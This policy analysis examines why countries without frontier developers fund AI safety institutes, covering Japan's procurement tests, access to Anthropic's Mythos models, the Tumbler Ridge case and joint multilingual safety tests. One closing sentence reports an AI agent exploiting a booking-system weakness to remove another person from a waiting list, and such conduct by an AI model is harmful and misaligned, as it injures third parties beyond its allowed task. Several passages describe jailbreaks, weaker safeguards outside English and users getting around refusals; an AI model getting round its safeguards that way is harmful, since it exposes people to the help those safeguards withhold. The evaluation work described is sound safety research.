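The third premise depends mostly on the British and American governments, whose institutes have had the best access to frontier developers. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes that they ask two questions before giving information to the Network: does it include a company's secrets, and could a leak help somebody build more capable models or do harm? The paper recommends sharing the information if both answers are no and keeping it from the Network if either is yes, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. Unclear cases need individual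 decisions.

| Thurnherr's tier | Examples | What a small institute gets |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers", shared by default | Standards for tests and risk estimates, testing software, definitions of AI incidents, lessons on running an institute | Help in building its own tests |
| "Gray area", decided case by case | Early research, detailed test methods, forecasts, test results after a model's release | Evidence about particular models, perhaps late or incomplete |
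| "High trust", kept from the Network | Access to models and test results before release, reports of cyberattacks on developers, model weights | Nothing, unless an ally makes a separate deal |

The tiers are one researcher's judgement of what would suit Britain and America, not a record of what the institutes share. They are still quite strong evidence for the third premise, because Thurnherr argues for more openness but would still withhold what a foreign government would most want in an emergency, the results of tests on a model that is about to be released. A country defending its power grid may not be able to wait for those results as a buyer can.

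Goodwill alone is also unlikely to solve the problem, given Thurnherr's reasons for secrecy. Developers may stop cooperating with an institute that shares their information, particularly where the law does not require them to provide it. A good test of dangerous abilities has to draw them out, so detailed test methods can also serve as instructions for doing so. Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. A British official could therefore value the Network highly and still refuse to tell counterparts in Nairobi or Seoul what is wrong with an unreleased model.

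The usual objection to funding a small institute is that it will only repeat British or American work with fewer people. Whether the repetition is wasteful depends on how similar the tests are. Suppose the British institute misses 20 per cent of serious flaws and a smaller Canadian team misses 50 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 10 per cent of flaws escape both teams, so even a mediocre second test halves the number that get through. If the Canadians use the same methods and overlook everything the British overlook, their tests find nothing new and 20 per cent still get through.

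Thurnherr warns that too much sharing could produce a "monoculture" of research in which every institute makes the same mistake. The information that is safest to share, such as test standards and software, would also make the institutes' tests more alike.

A small team is also useful when it runs no new tests. If Britain reported that a model had passed 94 per cent of a set of safety tests, a minister would need advisers who know what the tests cover and what harm the failures in the other 6 per cent could lead to. Using other people's results therefore requires duplicating some expertise, which is a reason to employ a few good people but not to build an institute of Britain's size.

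### Institutes that can measure but not compel

If governments paid for evaluation capacity to make better decisions, the institutes' findings should feed into decisions somewhere. Schwab and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether they do. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched for official documents on general-purpose AI in their twenty jurisdictions. They included 101 laws, guidance documents, national strategies and bills. They broke each document into provisions, normally one per section, and recorded who has to do what, whether the duty is binding and what happens if somebody ignores it. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. Where a completed search found nothing, the researchers recorded that too.

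Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation or verification across sixteen jurisdictions. Only six, a little over 4 per cent, were in binding law, compared with 22 per cent of the provisions in the whole study. Four of the six require a test or audit of some kind. Of those four, one covers AI in Brazilian courts, one is a check that the European Commission carries out itself, and two, in the EU's AI Act and South Korea's Framework Act, apply to the company that built the model. Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about the Korean provision, since they state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU binds developers in this way.

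Most of the other provisions call for organisations to check themselves. Ninety of the 136 mention self-assessment and thirty allow for an independent third party, with some overlap. Documents that call for a test seldom specify what counts as passing. Governments have also been building their own capacity. Thirty provisions assign evaluation to a national authority, and twenty-three set up resources such as institutes, test programmes and toolkits without requiring anyone to submit to a test.

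Eleven jurisdictions have a body for evaluating AI: the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, France, Switzerland, Australia, India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. It can supervise models already on the market and impose fines. The British institute has expertise but no statutory mandate, and it tests the models that companies choose to submit.

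A long guidance document produces more provisions than a short law, so the total of 136 measures how much governments have written about evaluation and is a poor guide to how much they do. New South Wales alone supplies thirteen of Australia's twenty-five provisions. The study leaves out defence and national security, where governments may well act on test results without publishing anything. It also records an institute's formal powers but not the influence of its advice. An institute can't ban a model, but it can report its findings to a minister or procurement office that may have powers it lacks.

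Canada's evaluation of foreign models is only loosely connected to regulation. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the National Research Council had recently advertised for staff to evaluate frontier models. The same expert did not expect a general AI law, because the government's priority was commercialisation, and thought little of the country's voluntary code, which the major frontier developers had not signed. Canada is therefore funding work to learn more about foreign models without having decided how it would respond if that work found problems. That is defensible if the government intends to learn first and legislate later, but it is almost as consistent with the government having wanted an institute for other reasons.

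### Japan: tests as a condition of sale

Japan's AI safety institute, J-AISI, lists three roles: helping the government by studying AI safety, evaluation methods and standards; serving as the country's hub for information on AI safety; and helping to build international consensus. It defines AI safety broadly enough to include fairness, privacy and transparency, and expects its work to encourage innovation as well as reduce risk. It did not start out as a body for judging foreign models, and an institute can develop evaluation methods and publish guidance on testing without testing American models itself.

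Much of its output has been of that kind, including guides to evaluation, red-teaming, data quality and responding to AI incidents, and a handbook for companies that want to appoint a chief AI officer. In September 2025 it released free testing software with its own sets of questions, and then invited about ten companies to suggest improvements. This seems to contradict the Japanese officials who complained in April 2026 that the institute had been unable to build its own evaluation tools. The most likely explanation is that the software helps businesses check their own products, while the officials meant tools for the harder job of testing frontier models.

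Japan's institute appears to be moving towards that harder job as it grows. The national AI plan that the cabinet approved in December 2025 gave it the task of carrying out technical evaluations of AI models. The prime minister has proposed expanding it towards the size of Britain's institute, with a focus on security and evaluation, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*. In March 2026 the secretariat had six teams, none of them named for evaluation, but by July it had three, including one called "Evaluation & Research".

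Besides judging foreign models, Japan's government wanted to reassure the public. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* quotes a draft of the December plan, which called it "crucial to dispel the public's concerns" about crime and false information. Better tests would serve both purposes. But if the government had only wanted to reassure people, it could have just published guides, which cost much less than a team that can examine models.

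Japan has also attached consequences to tests without giving its institute legal powers. In 2026 the government issued a guideline on how public bodies should buy and use generative AI. According to Schwab and colleagues, officials use check sheets that set testing and assessment requirements for the supplier. The system must be verified before it goes into use and again after a major update to the underlying model. The guideline also requires public bodies to report serious AI incidents within government, and suppliers have a reporting duty too.

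The requirements apply only to companies that sell to the government, but in practice other companies may follow them too. A Japanese expert interviewed for the study said that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of security screening for telecommunications suppliers, where the government issued guidance without naming its target and everyone understood which company it meant.

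The Japanese official in charge can't order a developer to change a model, so Schwab and colleagues class Japan among the countries where no enforcement follows a test. But a customer has less need of that power, since it can decline to buy. In the welfare-claims example, the test was worth $15 million only because the ministry could decline. The Japanese government has the same choice over its own purchases, and a supplier that wants the contract has a reason to fix the flaw for everybody. Other countries may follow. South Korea's Public Procurement Service is developing criteria for AI that cover performance, reliability and risk management, according to the OECD.

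The check sheets still require officials who can evaluate AI models well enough to recognise a bad answer from a supplier, and a model can change considerably between major updates. Procurement rules also do little to protect a Japanese teenager who uses a foreign chatbot at home. The method also assumes that the developer wants to sell, but Japan faced a different problem in 2026.

### Who got access to Claude Mythos Preview

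On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about fifty companies and institutions access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. As of May, the British AI Security Institute was the only institution outside the United States with access, according to the Korean news site Digital Today. Other governments learned that the model could break into their banks, but they could not examine it.

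Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met Anthropic's executives and told The Logic that he was confident in the government's safety measures. He cited the capabilities of the safety institute and of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, an arm of the country's signals intelligence agency. Little of his confidence can have come from their tests of Mythos Preview, since the Canadian government did not yet have the model.

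South Korea tried hardest to use its institute to join Glasswing. In April its science minister promised to look closely at joining, with the institute at the centre of the effort. On 11 May the institute's head, Kim Myung-joo, joined officials from the foreign ministry, the intelligence service and other agencies in talks with Anthropic. Kim was not optimistic. Japan and Canada had signed memorandums with the company and still had not joined, and Korea had not even signed one.

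Japan approached the American government as well as the company. *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* reports that officials of Japan's three largest banks met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in May, and that the American side signalled it would look favourably on giving them access to Mythos. The Japanese government had made the same request. At a press conference on 2 June, the Financial Services Agency (2026) said it was coordinating closely with the cybersecurity minister and the National Cybersecurity Office.

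On the same day, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries, and all three governments got what they wanted. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reports that the Japanese government and some financial institutions received access. Herald Business lists the Korean members as Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), a public cybersecurity body.

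| Country | Access | Who received it | Known part of the safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | By May 2026 | AI Security Institute | Received the model itself |
| Canada | June 2026 | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Cited by the minister before Canada had access |
| Japan | June 2026 | Government and some financial institutions; the National Cybersecurity Office coordinates repairs | Had a memorandum with Anthropic from October 2025 |
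| South Korea | June 2026 | KISA and three companies | Its head took part in the May talks |

The three countries without a frontier developer all had an institute and still waited two months, so an institute was clearly not enough. It was probably not necessary either. Schwab and colleagues found national evaluation bodies in only ten of the countries they studied, and the June expansion reached more than fifteen. Unless several others have institutes that the study did not cover, some countries were included without one. Either Kim's fear about the missing memorandum was exaggerated or Korea solved the problem within three weeks.

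This is partly because Anthropic was offering the model through Glasswing as a tool for defending networks, and cybersecurity agencies and banks have networks to defend. A safety institute wants access to find out what the model can do and whether its safeguards work. KISA's engineers will learn something about the model's abilities by using it, but they have no particular reason to measure those abilities or to test how the model behaves outside cybersecurity.

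Britain's institute is the only one that seems to have obtained early access by being good at testing. In return for access, a team of its size gives a developer expert testing that the company would otherwise have to do or buy. A team of thirty that mostly writes guidance has less to offer. But Britain also has Google DeepMind's head office, an unusually close intelligence relationship with the United States and a 2024 agreement with Washington on AI safety, so its early access can't be credited to the institute alone.

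Access could be withdrawn even after it was granted. On 12 June, ten days after the expansion, Anthropic took two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline for all its customers after the Trump administration ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using them. Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, had been in public use for only a few days. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) reports that the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic guessed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, a problem the company considered narrow.

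Foreign governments now had conflicting accounts from a developer with a product to sell and an ally that would not explain itself. A capable institute could have tested Fable 5 in those few days and formed its own opinion of the safeguards, but even a correct opinion would not have restored access. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying too heavily on a few American providers, according to Fortune (2026). The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) describes how the order strengthened calls for home-grown AI in South Korea. An institute does little to address these concerns, which are more about the supply of AI than knowledge of it.

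Two weeks later the administration let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 organisations that it trusted, all of them American, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). When the Network met in Seoul in July, delegates asked the US government for earlier notice of similar steps. Kim told Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, that tighter American and Chinese controls could leave countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage. Having institutes let these governments complain together, which has some value but falls far short of access.

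Even Britain had to negotiate to keep its early access to American models. Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models* refers to reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share models with the British institute until American authorities had assessed them. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access after work with the US government, and that it had received Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Argon. A smaller institute can hardly expect to rely on a developer's goodwill if one with 200 staff and the best reputation in the field needs US consent.

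Japan has pursued several routes at once. In June the government proposed revising its six-month-old national AI plan to add more cooperation with foreign agencies and developers. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* links the change to models like Mythos. In November the government was planning to ask American AI companies for early data on software vulnerabilities, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*. A list of the vulnerabilities a model has found may be more useful for defending a bank than the model itself, and the National Cybersecurity Office can act on such a list even if no one in Japan has evaluated the model.

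## Protecting people who use foreign AI at home

Many residents of Canada and Japan already use ordinary foreign chatbots at home or at work, though few will ever use a restricted model like Mythos Preview. Domestic deployment safety means preventing harm to a country's own residents from models already in use there. A tester might check whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a Farsi speaker in Toronto, or refers a suicidal user in Nairobi to an American helpline.

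A government that funds an institute for this reason has to believe that some harms vary by country, that developers will overlook them, and that an institute would be better at finding them than existing authorities. For the institute to protect users, someone also has to fix the problems it finds.

### Harms that a foreign developer may overlook

Suppose a safety test in one language costs $300,000, and fixing the faults it finds would save the developer $1 per user in lost customers and lawsuits and spare each user $10 of harm. In a language with 100,000 users, the developer would save $100,000, so it wouldn't run the test, even though those users would gain $1 million. In English, with hundreds of millions of users, the developer would save hundreds of millions of dollars, so it would run the test.

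These figures are invented, but developers do seem to behave this way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body founded by leading American developers, acknowledges that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English. Most safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

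Laws differ between countries too, so the same reply can be harmful in one and harmless in another. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Canada's institute tested two models in Cantonese. Its staff translated the prompts for Hong Kong but judged the replies by Canadian law and the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. This made some prompts meant to test for misuse invalid. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an answer that would be low-risk elsewhere may give an attacker real help in a country with weak controls on biological materials.

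Emergency services are local as well, so a chatbot has to give a user in distress the right helpline for their country, and its developer has to know which police force to call. When a ministry connects a foreign model to its own benefits records, it creates a system that exists nowhere else and that the model's developer may never see.

Testing for such harms therefore mainly benefits the country that does it, though Canada's work in Telugu could also help people in India, which does not belong to the Network. Few foreign governments have a reason to check whether a chatbot gives Canadians the right helpline, so Canada cannot rely on others to do it. The Frontier Model Forum considers national institutes well placed to bring together native speakers and technical experts. It is probably right, but its members also gain if taxpayers fund tests the members could pay for.

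### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a Canadian user's ChatGPT account. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, later explained in a letter to ministers that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence. Some safety staff had wanted to alert the police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

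On 10 February 2026 the same user killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then passed it to the police.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa. He and other ministers threatened to change the law quickly if the company did not improve its procedures, as Osman (2026) reports in *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*. Two days after the meeting, OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police, referrals to local helplines and better detection of banned users who return. It also offered to work with the government on the company's criteria for reporting users to the police. OpenAI had already loosened these criteria, and said it would have reported the account under the new ones. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia,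 called the changes "cold comfort" and said companies could not be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds.

On 4 March Solomon spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman's commitments closely resembled those in the letter, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Solomon said OpenAI would also review previously flagged cases under its new standards, but the company did not specifically confirm this when BetaKit asked. He said it would also produce a report on its new systems for identifying high-risk users, which he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine. He would also ask the institute to examine the company's model, according to a Canadian Press report carried by the radio station CKOM.

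On 10 April Solomon said that the institute now had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report. "We will get accountability," he promised (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*). He did not say whether the institute was also testing the model. Reading a company's protocol for deciding which conversations go to the police requires different skills from testing a model.

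### What the institute's access achieved

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute does not appear to have published its report. In July 2026 its page listed only one item under findings and best practices, its advice on what information evaluators should share. The institute may well have advised Solomon privately, since he had asked for advice to his office, but residents can't assess that advice without seeing it.

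It is also hard to find anything that the institute changed. OpenAI made its promises in February and early March, before Solomon announced that the institute had access, and there is no public sign that the institute's advice led to further promises.

Much of what the public has since learned came from a journalist. As of March, OpenAI had not shared the attacker's conversations with the Canadian government. Six months later, Mark Follman of the American magazine Mother Jones published the first account of what both ChatGPT accounts contained. According to Vennavally-Rao, Follman found that the chatbot sometimes refused requests but that the attacker got around the refusals. Follman also asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, and the company declined to answer. In December, a US judge ordered the release of ChatGPT records in litigation over the shooting, according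 to The Logic.

The institute almost certainly got its access because of political pressure. Ministers had threatened legislation, British Columbia's chief coroner had announced an inquest that would consider the role of AI, and Solomon had told OpenAI to "protect our children or the hammer comes down". Nothing suggests that the company wanted the institute's help, although developers do seem to want help from the British one. The institute still made Solomon's demand more useful, because he could send OpenAI's technical documents to specialists instead of judging them himself.

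Better testing might not have prevented the shooting. The chatbot's safeguards failed in English, the language that developers test most, so the weakness was hardly specific to Canada. Deciding whether to call the police was more of a domestic matter, and a difficult one. Suppose 10 million people in a country use a chatbot and ten of them are planning an attack. A system that flags nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, will produce nine correct warnings and about 1,000 false ones.

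With the right data, an institute could measure these error rates and perhaps help reduce them. But it has no special authority to decide how many innocent people a company should report to catch one attacker. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that lower, mandatory reporting thresholds could harm privacy, and compared them to having Google monitor and report on people's emails. The media commentator Amber Mac replied that chatbots are different because they are designed to be agreeable and persuasive.

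### Joint tests in ten languages

The institutes have done more testing of domestic risks together, through the Network, than separately. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) count three published joint exercises: a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024, a multilingual test of chatbots in February 2025 and a test of AI agents in July 2025. They found none after that.

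Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the chatbot exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages, wrote the guide for human reviewers and led the analysis. A Japanese research institute had built one of the three sets of prompts, and Japan's safety institute repeated the Japanese test independently.

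The institutes translated English prompts into nine other languages, using machines and people, and native speakers checked the results. Singapore then gave two models the prompts and had a third model judge whether each reply was acceptable. Finally, human reviewers judged the replies, and their verdict was used when they disagreed with the AI judge.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for the agent exercise. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity, which the table leaves out. The agents could use simulated tools, such as email or a payment service, and reviewers examined each step the agents took as well as the result.

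| | Chatbots, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both with public weights | A larger closed model and a smaller one with public weights, both unnamed |
| Languages | English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu |
| Risks | Privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, jailbreaking | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information |
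| Size | 699 prompts in the full set, fewer in some languages | 156 tasks per language |
| Average share that human reviewers passed | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
| Disagreement between AI judges and humans | Up to 18.9% (Japanese) | 15–36% for one judge, 23–41% for the other |

Chatbot safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, though every language came within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. Japanese and Mandarin also lagged, so the gap was not limited to languages with little training data. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts.

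English was not always the safest language. On privacy, its acceptability rate was about 8 per cent below that of the best other language for one model and about 14 per cent below for the other. The smaller gap may be due to chance. There were 148 privacy prompts, so if about 80 per cent of replies are acceptable, two languages could easily differ by roughly 9 percentage points by chance, and comparing English with the best of several languages makes a large gap even more likely. In Cantonese, which Canada tested on fewer prompts, reviewers found no significant disadvantage compared with English.

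The AI judge's mistakes are the strongest argument for employing native speakers. In Japanese, it disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of replies, a larger share than the safety gap the institutes were trying to measure. Its most common mistake was to accept replies that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. A developer that relied on such a judge would probably overestimate its model's safety in Japanese.

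*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a wider gap in a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model gave no unsafe replies to 75 harmful prompts in English, but gave 35 unsafe replies (9.3 per cent) to 375 prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The difference is probably real, because if the true English rate were 4 per cent, the model would have only about a 5 per cent chance of giving no unsafe replies to 75 prompts. But the test used machine translation and an AI judge, the two shortcuts that had caused problems in the Network's exercise.

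For agents, the evidence that safeguards are weaker outside English is much more limited. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but only one of the two models showed this advantage. With 156 tasks, chance alone can move a pass rate by about 8 percentage points in either direction. Errors in translating the tools' code also caused some failures.

The low pass rates for agents reflect more than willingness to help with fraud. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use its tools. In English, agents failed about 30 per cent of harmless tasks because of execution errors. A more capable agent would make fewer of these errors, but it might also be better at committing fraud.

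These findings are not a reliable guide to the chatbots people use now, because Mistral Large, Gemma 2 and the Llama model all date from 2024, and the main results of the joint exercises come from a single run in each language. The Frontier Model Forum still described weaker safety outside English as a problem in July 2026, so the weakness probably persists, but its current size is unknown.

### Who benefited from the tests

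If the institutes took part mainly to protect their residents, they would probably have chosen those residents' languages and published results people could use. They did so only partly.

Canada contributed in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Cantonese is among the ten languages most spoken in Canadian homes, so this was useful to many residents. But Canada did not cover Canadian French or any Indigenous language, which foreign institutes are unlikely to test. The Network wanted some languages with a lot of training data and some with little, and chose from those its members' staff could speak. Singapore's choices were closer to its domestic needs, since the chatbot test covered English, Malay and Mandarin, three of the country's four official languages.

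The published results do little to help someone choose a model, because the report labels the two chatbots only Model A and Model B. Their scores in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category, but a Kenyan hospital could not tell which one to avoid. Vij and colleagues explain that the main purpose was to develop a common way of testing, and that the results were secondary. Better methods may eventually protect residents, particularly as Singapore put the prompts and software online for others to reuse.

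Kenya's role grew between the two exercises. In the first, its staff reviewed replies in Kiswahili. In the second, they also wrote ten fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, so an international test covered a risk that Kenyans had chosen. But Singapore ran those tasks and set the rules for scoring them. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises, while Australia, France and South Korea each ran one at least once. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose this role.

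Repeating tests matters for domestic safety because developers keep replacing their models. A Kenyan institute with its own computing power could test each new chatbot in Kiswahili soon after its release. Adan and colleagues report that Kenya's safety institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, which is more than the Network's own documents show, but they found no public evidence of dedicated computing power. Lack of money is less likely to explain why Canada has no recorded model runs, since it can surely afford the computers.

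### Whether existing authorities could do the work

Governments had ways to protect people from foreign technology companies before they had AI safety institutes. Police investigate threats, consumer authorities deal with unsafe products, and privacy commissioners examine how companies use personal data. Canadian investigators did not need a safety institute's mandate to find that OpenAI had not respected the country's privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, a finding reported by the news site Narcity.

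These authorities are less suited to finding faults before anyone complains. A police force deals with individual threats, and a privacy commissioner would not normally test whether a chatbot's suicide safeguards work in Cantonese. Such testing takes engineers, native speakers and hundreds of repeated prompts. The police, the privacy commissioner and the health ministry could each hire these specialists, but they would compete for the same few people. One technical team serving all of them would probably be cheaper. That is a good argument for a shared testing service, though the service could be part of an existing regulator and need not be called an AI safety institute.

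A shared team with only advisory powers, like Canada's institute, could not order a company to fix a problem or prove that it had kept a promise. For example, without access to OpenAI's records, the Canadian institute cannot check whether the company reviewed its old flagged cases. Taylor Owen, a member of Canada's expert group on online safety, told Osman that governments need regulation to ensure compliance and should not merely use the threat of it to encourage companies.

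*Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a brief from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, which Owen directs, argues for bringing chatbots under online harms law immediately. Besides Tumbler Ridge, it cites the use of xAI's chatbot Grok to create millions of sexualised images of women and children without their consent. An evaluation could have revealed that Grok would produce such images, but stopping it required the company to act, or an authority that could compel it to. Geist opposes this legal route in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026).

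The Canadian government chose to regulate. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, would set safety requirements for social media and AI chatbots and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce them (Government of Canada, 2026). Chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have crisis procedures for cases involving self-harm or suicide (CFJC Today, *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate chatbots*, 2026). The commission could impose "massive fines" (Osman and Patriquin, *Online harms bill would give new regulator power to slap massive fines*, 2026).

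The institute could help such a commission by testing whether a company's crisis procedures work in the languages Canadians speak. But protecting chatbot users was probably only a small part of why Canada first funded it. The government created the institute fifteen months before the shooting, gave it the OpenAI work only under public pressure, and then proposed a different body to police chatbots. Domestic protection is a more convincing motive in Japan, where the government is paying for tools to check Japanese-language output. In the joint exercise, an AI judge was least reliable in Japanese.

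## Public trust, AI adoption and domestic industry

Governments also have an economic reason to fund AI safety work. They want residents and firms to use AI, which people may refuse to do if they distrust it, and they want local companies to be able to sell it. Schwab and colleagues study only how to control AI's risks, but they accept that for many governments without a frontier developer, getting a fair share of AI's benefits is more pressing.

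Governments that want people to adopt AI and governments that want to prevent harm from it usually do the same work, and they act differently only in awkward cases. Suppose patients refuse a hospital's tool for sorting emergency cases, even though it makes fewer mistakes than the staff. A government concerned only with harm done by AI would do nothing, whereas one that wants adoption would pay for an independent test and publicise the result. If millions of people trusted a chatbot that often got drug doses wrong, a government trying to prevent harm would warn them immediately. One trying to raise adoption might let the developer fix the fault quietly, since a public warning could put people off AI altogether.

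Most governments want AI to be both widely adopted and safe, and a far-sighted one would not want its citizens to depend on a product likely to cause a scandal. Still, a government that mainly wants adoption would probably spend on things customers can see, such as certificates, and be uncomfortable publishing bad test results.

### Trust in Canada's "AI for All" strategy

"AI for All", the national strategy that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published in June 2026, states the motive most fully. It says that "Trust makes adoption possible" and argues that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they use it, that few businesses do, that people will not adopt technology they consider dangerous, and that safeguards will reassure them.

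Only 12 per cent of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and the government wants 60 per cent to use it by 2034. The strategy cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems and 44th on training and literacy. Thirty-six per cent of Canadians think AI is harmful to society, and 34 per cent think it is good.

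The strategy's only sentence on the safety institute promises it the new C$50 million to track emerging risks, advance technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". The sentence appears under a heading about safe and trustworthy infrastructure, in a list that also includes a Canada Trusted AI Certification programme to help people identify trustworthy products. When Canada's Prime Minister launched the strategy, he also listed the institute's evaluations under building trust. But the label that a shopper or small firm might see would come from the certification programme, and the strategy does not specify whether the institute will have any part in it.

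Officials hope that AI will add 3 per cent to Canada's GDP, or about C$96 billion a year at the economy's present size. The institute's extra C$50 million is about one two-thousandth of that. The institute would therefore not have to cause much of the growth to pay for itself, but it is hard to show that it would cause any.

Some of the strategy's own figures suggest that distrust is not what keeps Canadian businesses from adopting AI. Officials call low literacy and low trust "the binding constraints" on deeper use of AI, but they also cite Statistics Canada's finding that 78 per cent of firms without AI do not see how it would benefit their goods or services. If 88 per cent of firms have not adopted AI, those that see no benefit make up about 69 per cent of all firms. Even if every other firm adopted it, use would reach only about 31 per cent, roughly half the target. Distrust may affect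 what managers think AI is good for, but a business that sees no use for AI is unlikely to start using it just because a laboratory in Ottawa has tested a model for biological risks.

Individual Canadians also use AI more than their distrust would suggest. The strategy ranks them 15th in the world, with 37 per cent using AI. Trust may be partly a result of use. Carney's office warned at the launch that slow adoption "risks undermining public trust", which reverses the strategy's main argument that low trust slows adoption. If people come to trust AI by using it, free training would build more trust than safety tests would.

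The spending fits this second reading better. The strategy sets aside C$500 million to expand a regional programme for AI adoption and commercialisation, and points small firms to another C$500 million in financing from a state-owned bank. Each sum is ten times the institute's new funding. Although officials call trust the strategy's "north star", they evidently regard cost and expertise as bigger obstacles to adoption than safety.

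### Singapore's market for testing

Singapore was trying to make AI trustworthy for business before it had a safety institute. In May 2022, two years before the government designated the institute and six months before ChatGPT came out, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released AI Verify for an international pilot. AI Verify is a testing framework and software toolkit that companies can use to check their own AI systems. According to IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*, the agency consulted companies including Google, Microsoft, the bank DBS and Singapore Airlines while developing it, and more than 50 firms joined the pilot. IMDA then set up the AI Verify Foundation to bring in outside developers. Few governments were worried about frontier models in 2022, so Singapore can't have come up with the commercial motive later to justify an institute it created for other reasons.

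Since then the government has moved from giving companies tools to building an industry that tests AI for them. On 14 October 2026 the foundation launched a scheme to accredit AI testing firms. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) names the first five: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The foundation checks a firm's technical skills, finances and operations, and the accreditation lasts a year. When the government announced the plan in May, the foundation said it wanted a "pipeline of competent testing firms" for fields from healthcare to hiring, according to *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), on the site of EDB, the country's investment agency.

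The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* is industrial policy as well as safety policy. It is free for testing firms, introduces them to potential customers and lets them help write the emerging standards. In return, they must commit to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation covers particular kinds of test and does not certify that any AI system is safe, and a test result does not cover changes made afterwards. Customers therefore have to trust the foundation to judge the tester, the tester to judge the product, and the product's maker not to have changed it since.

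The testers need only a bank's or hospital's finished application, not an unreleased model. In *AI도 출시 전 '안전검사'…AIDX가 키우는 싱가포르 제3자 검증 생태계* (정, 2026), Yifan Jia, who runs AIDX, says that a service is not safe just because the model inside it is. The safety institute plays a supporting role, and IMDA drew on its work for a guide to testing AI agents, released on the same day as the accreditation scheme. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent that exploited a weakness in a gym's booking system to remove someone else from a waiting list. He said the aim was to help organisations "adopt AI with greater confidence".

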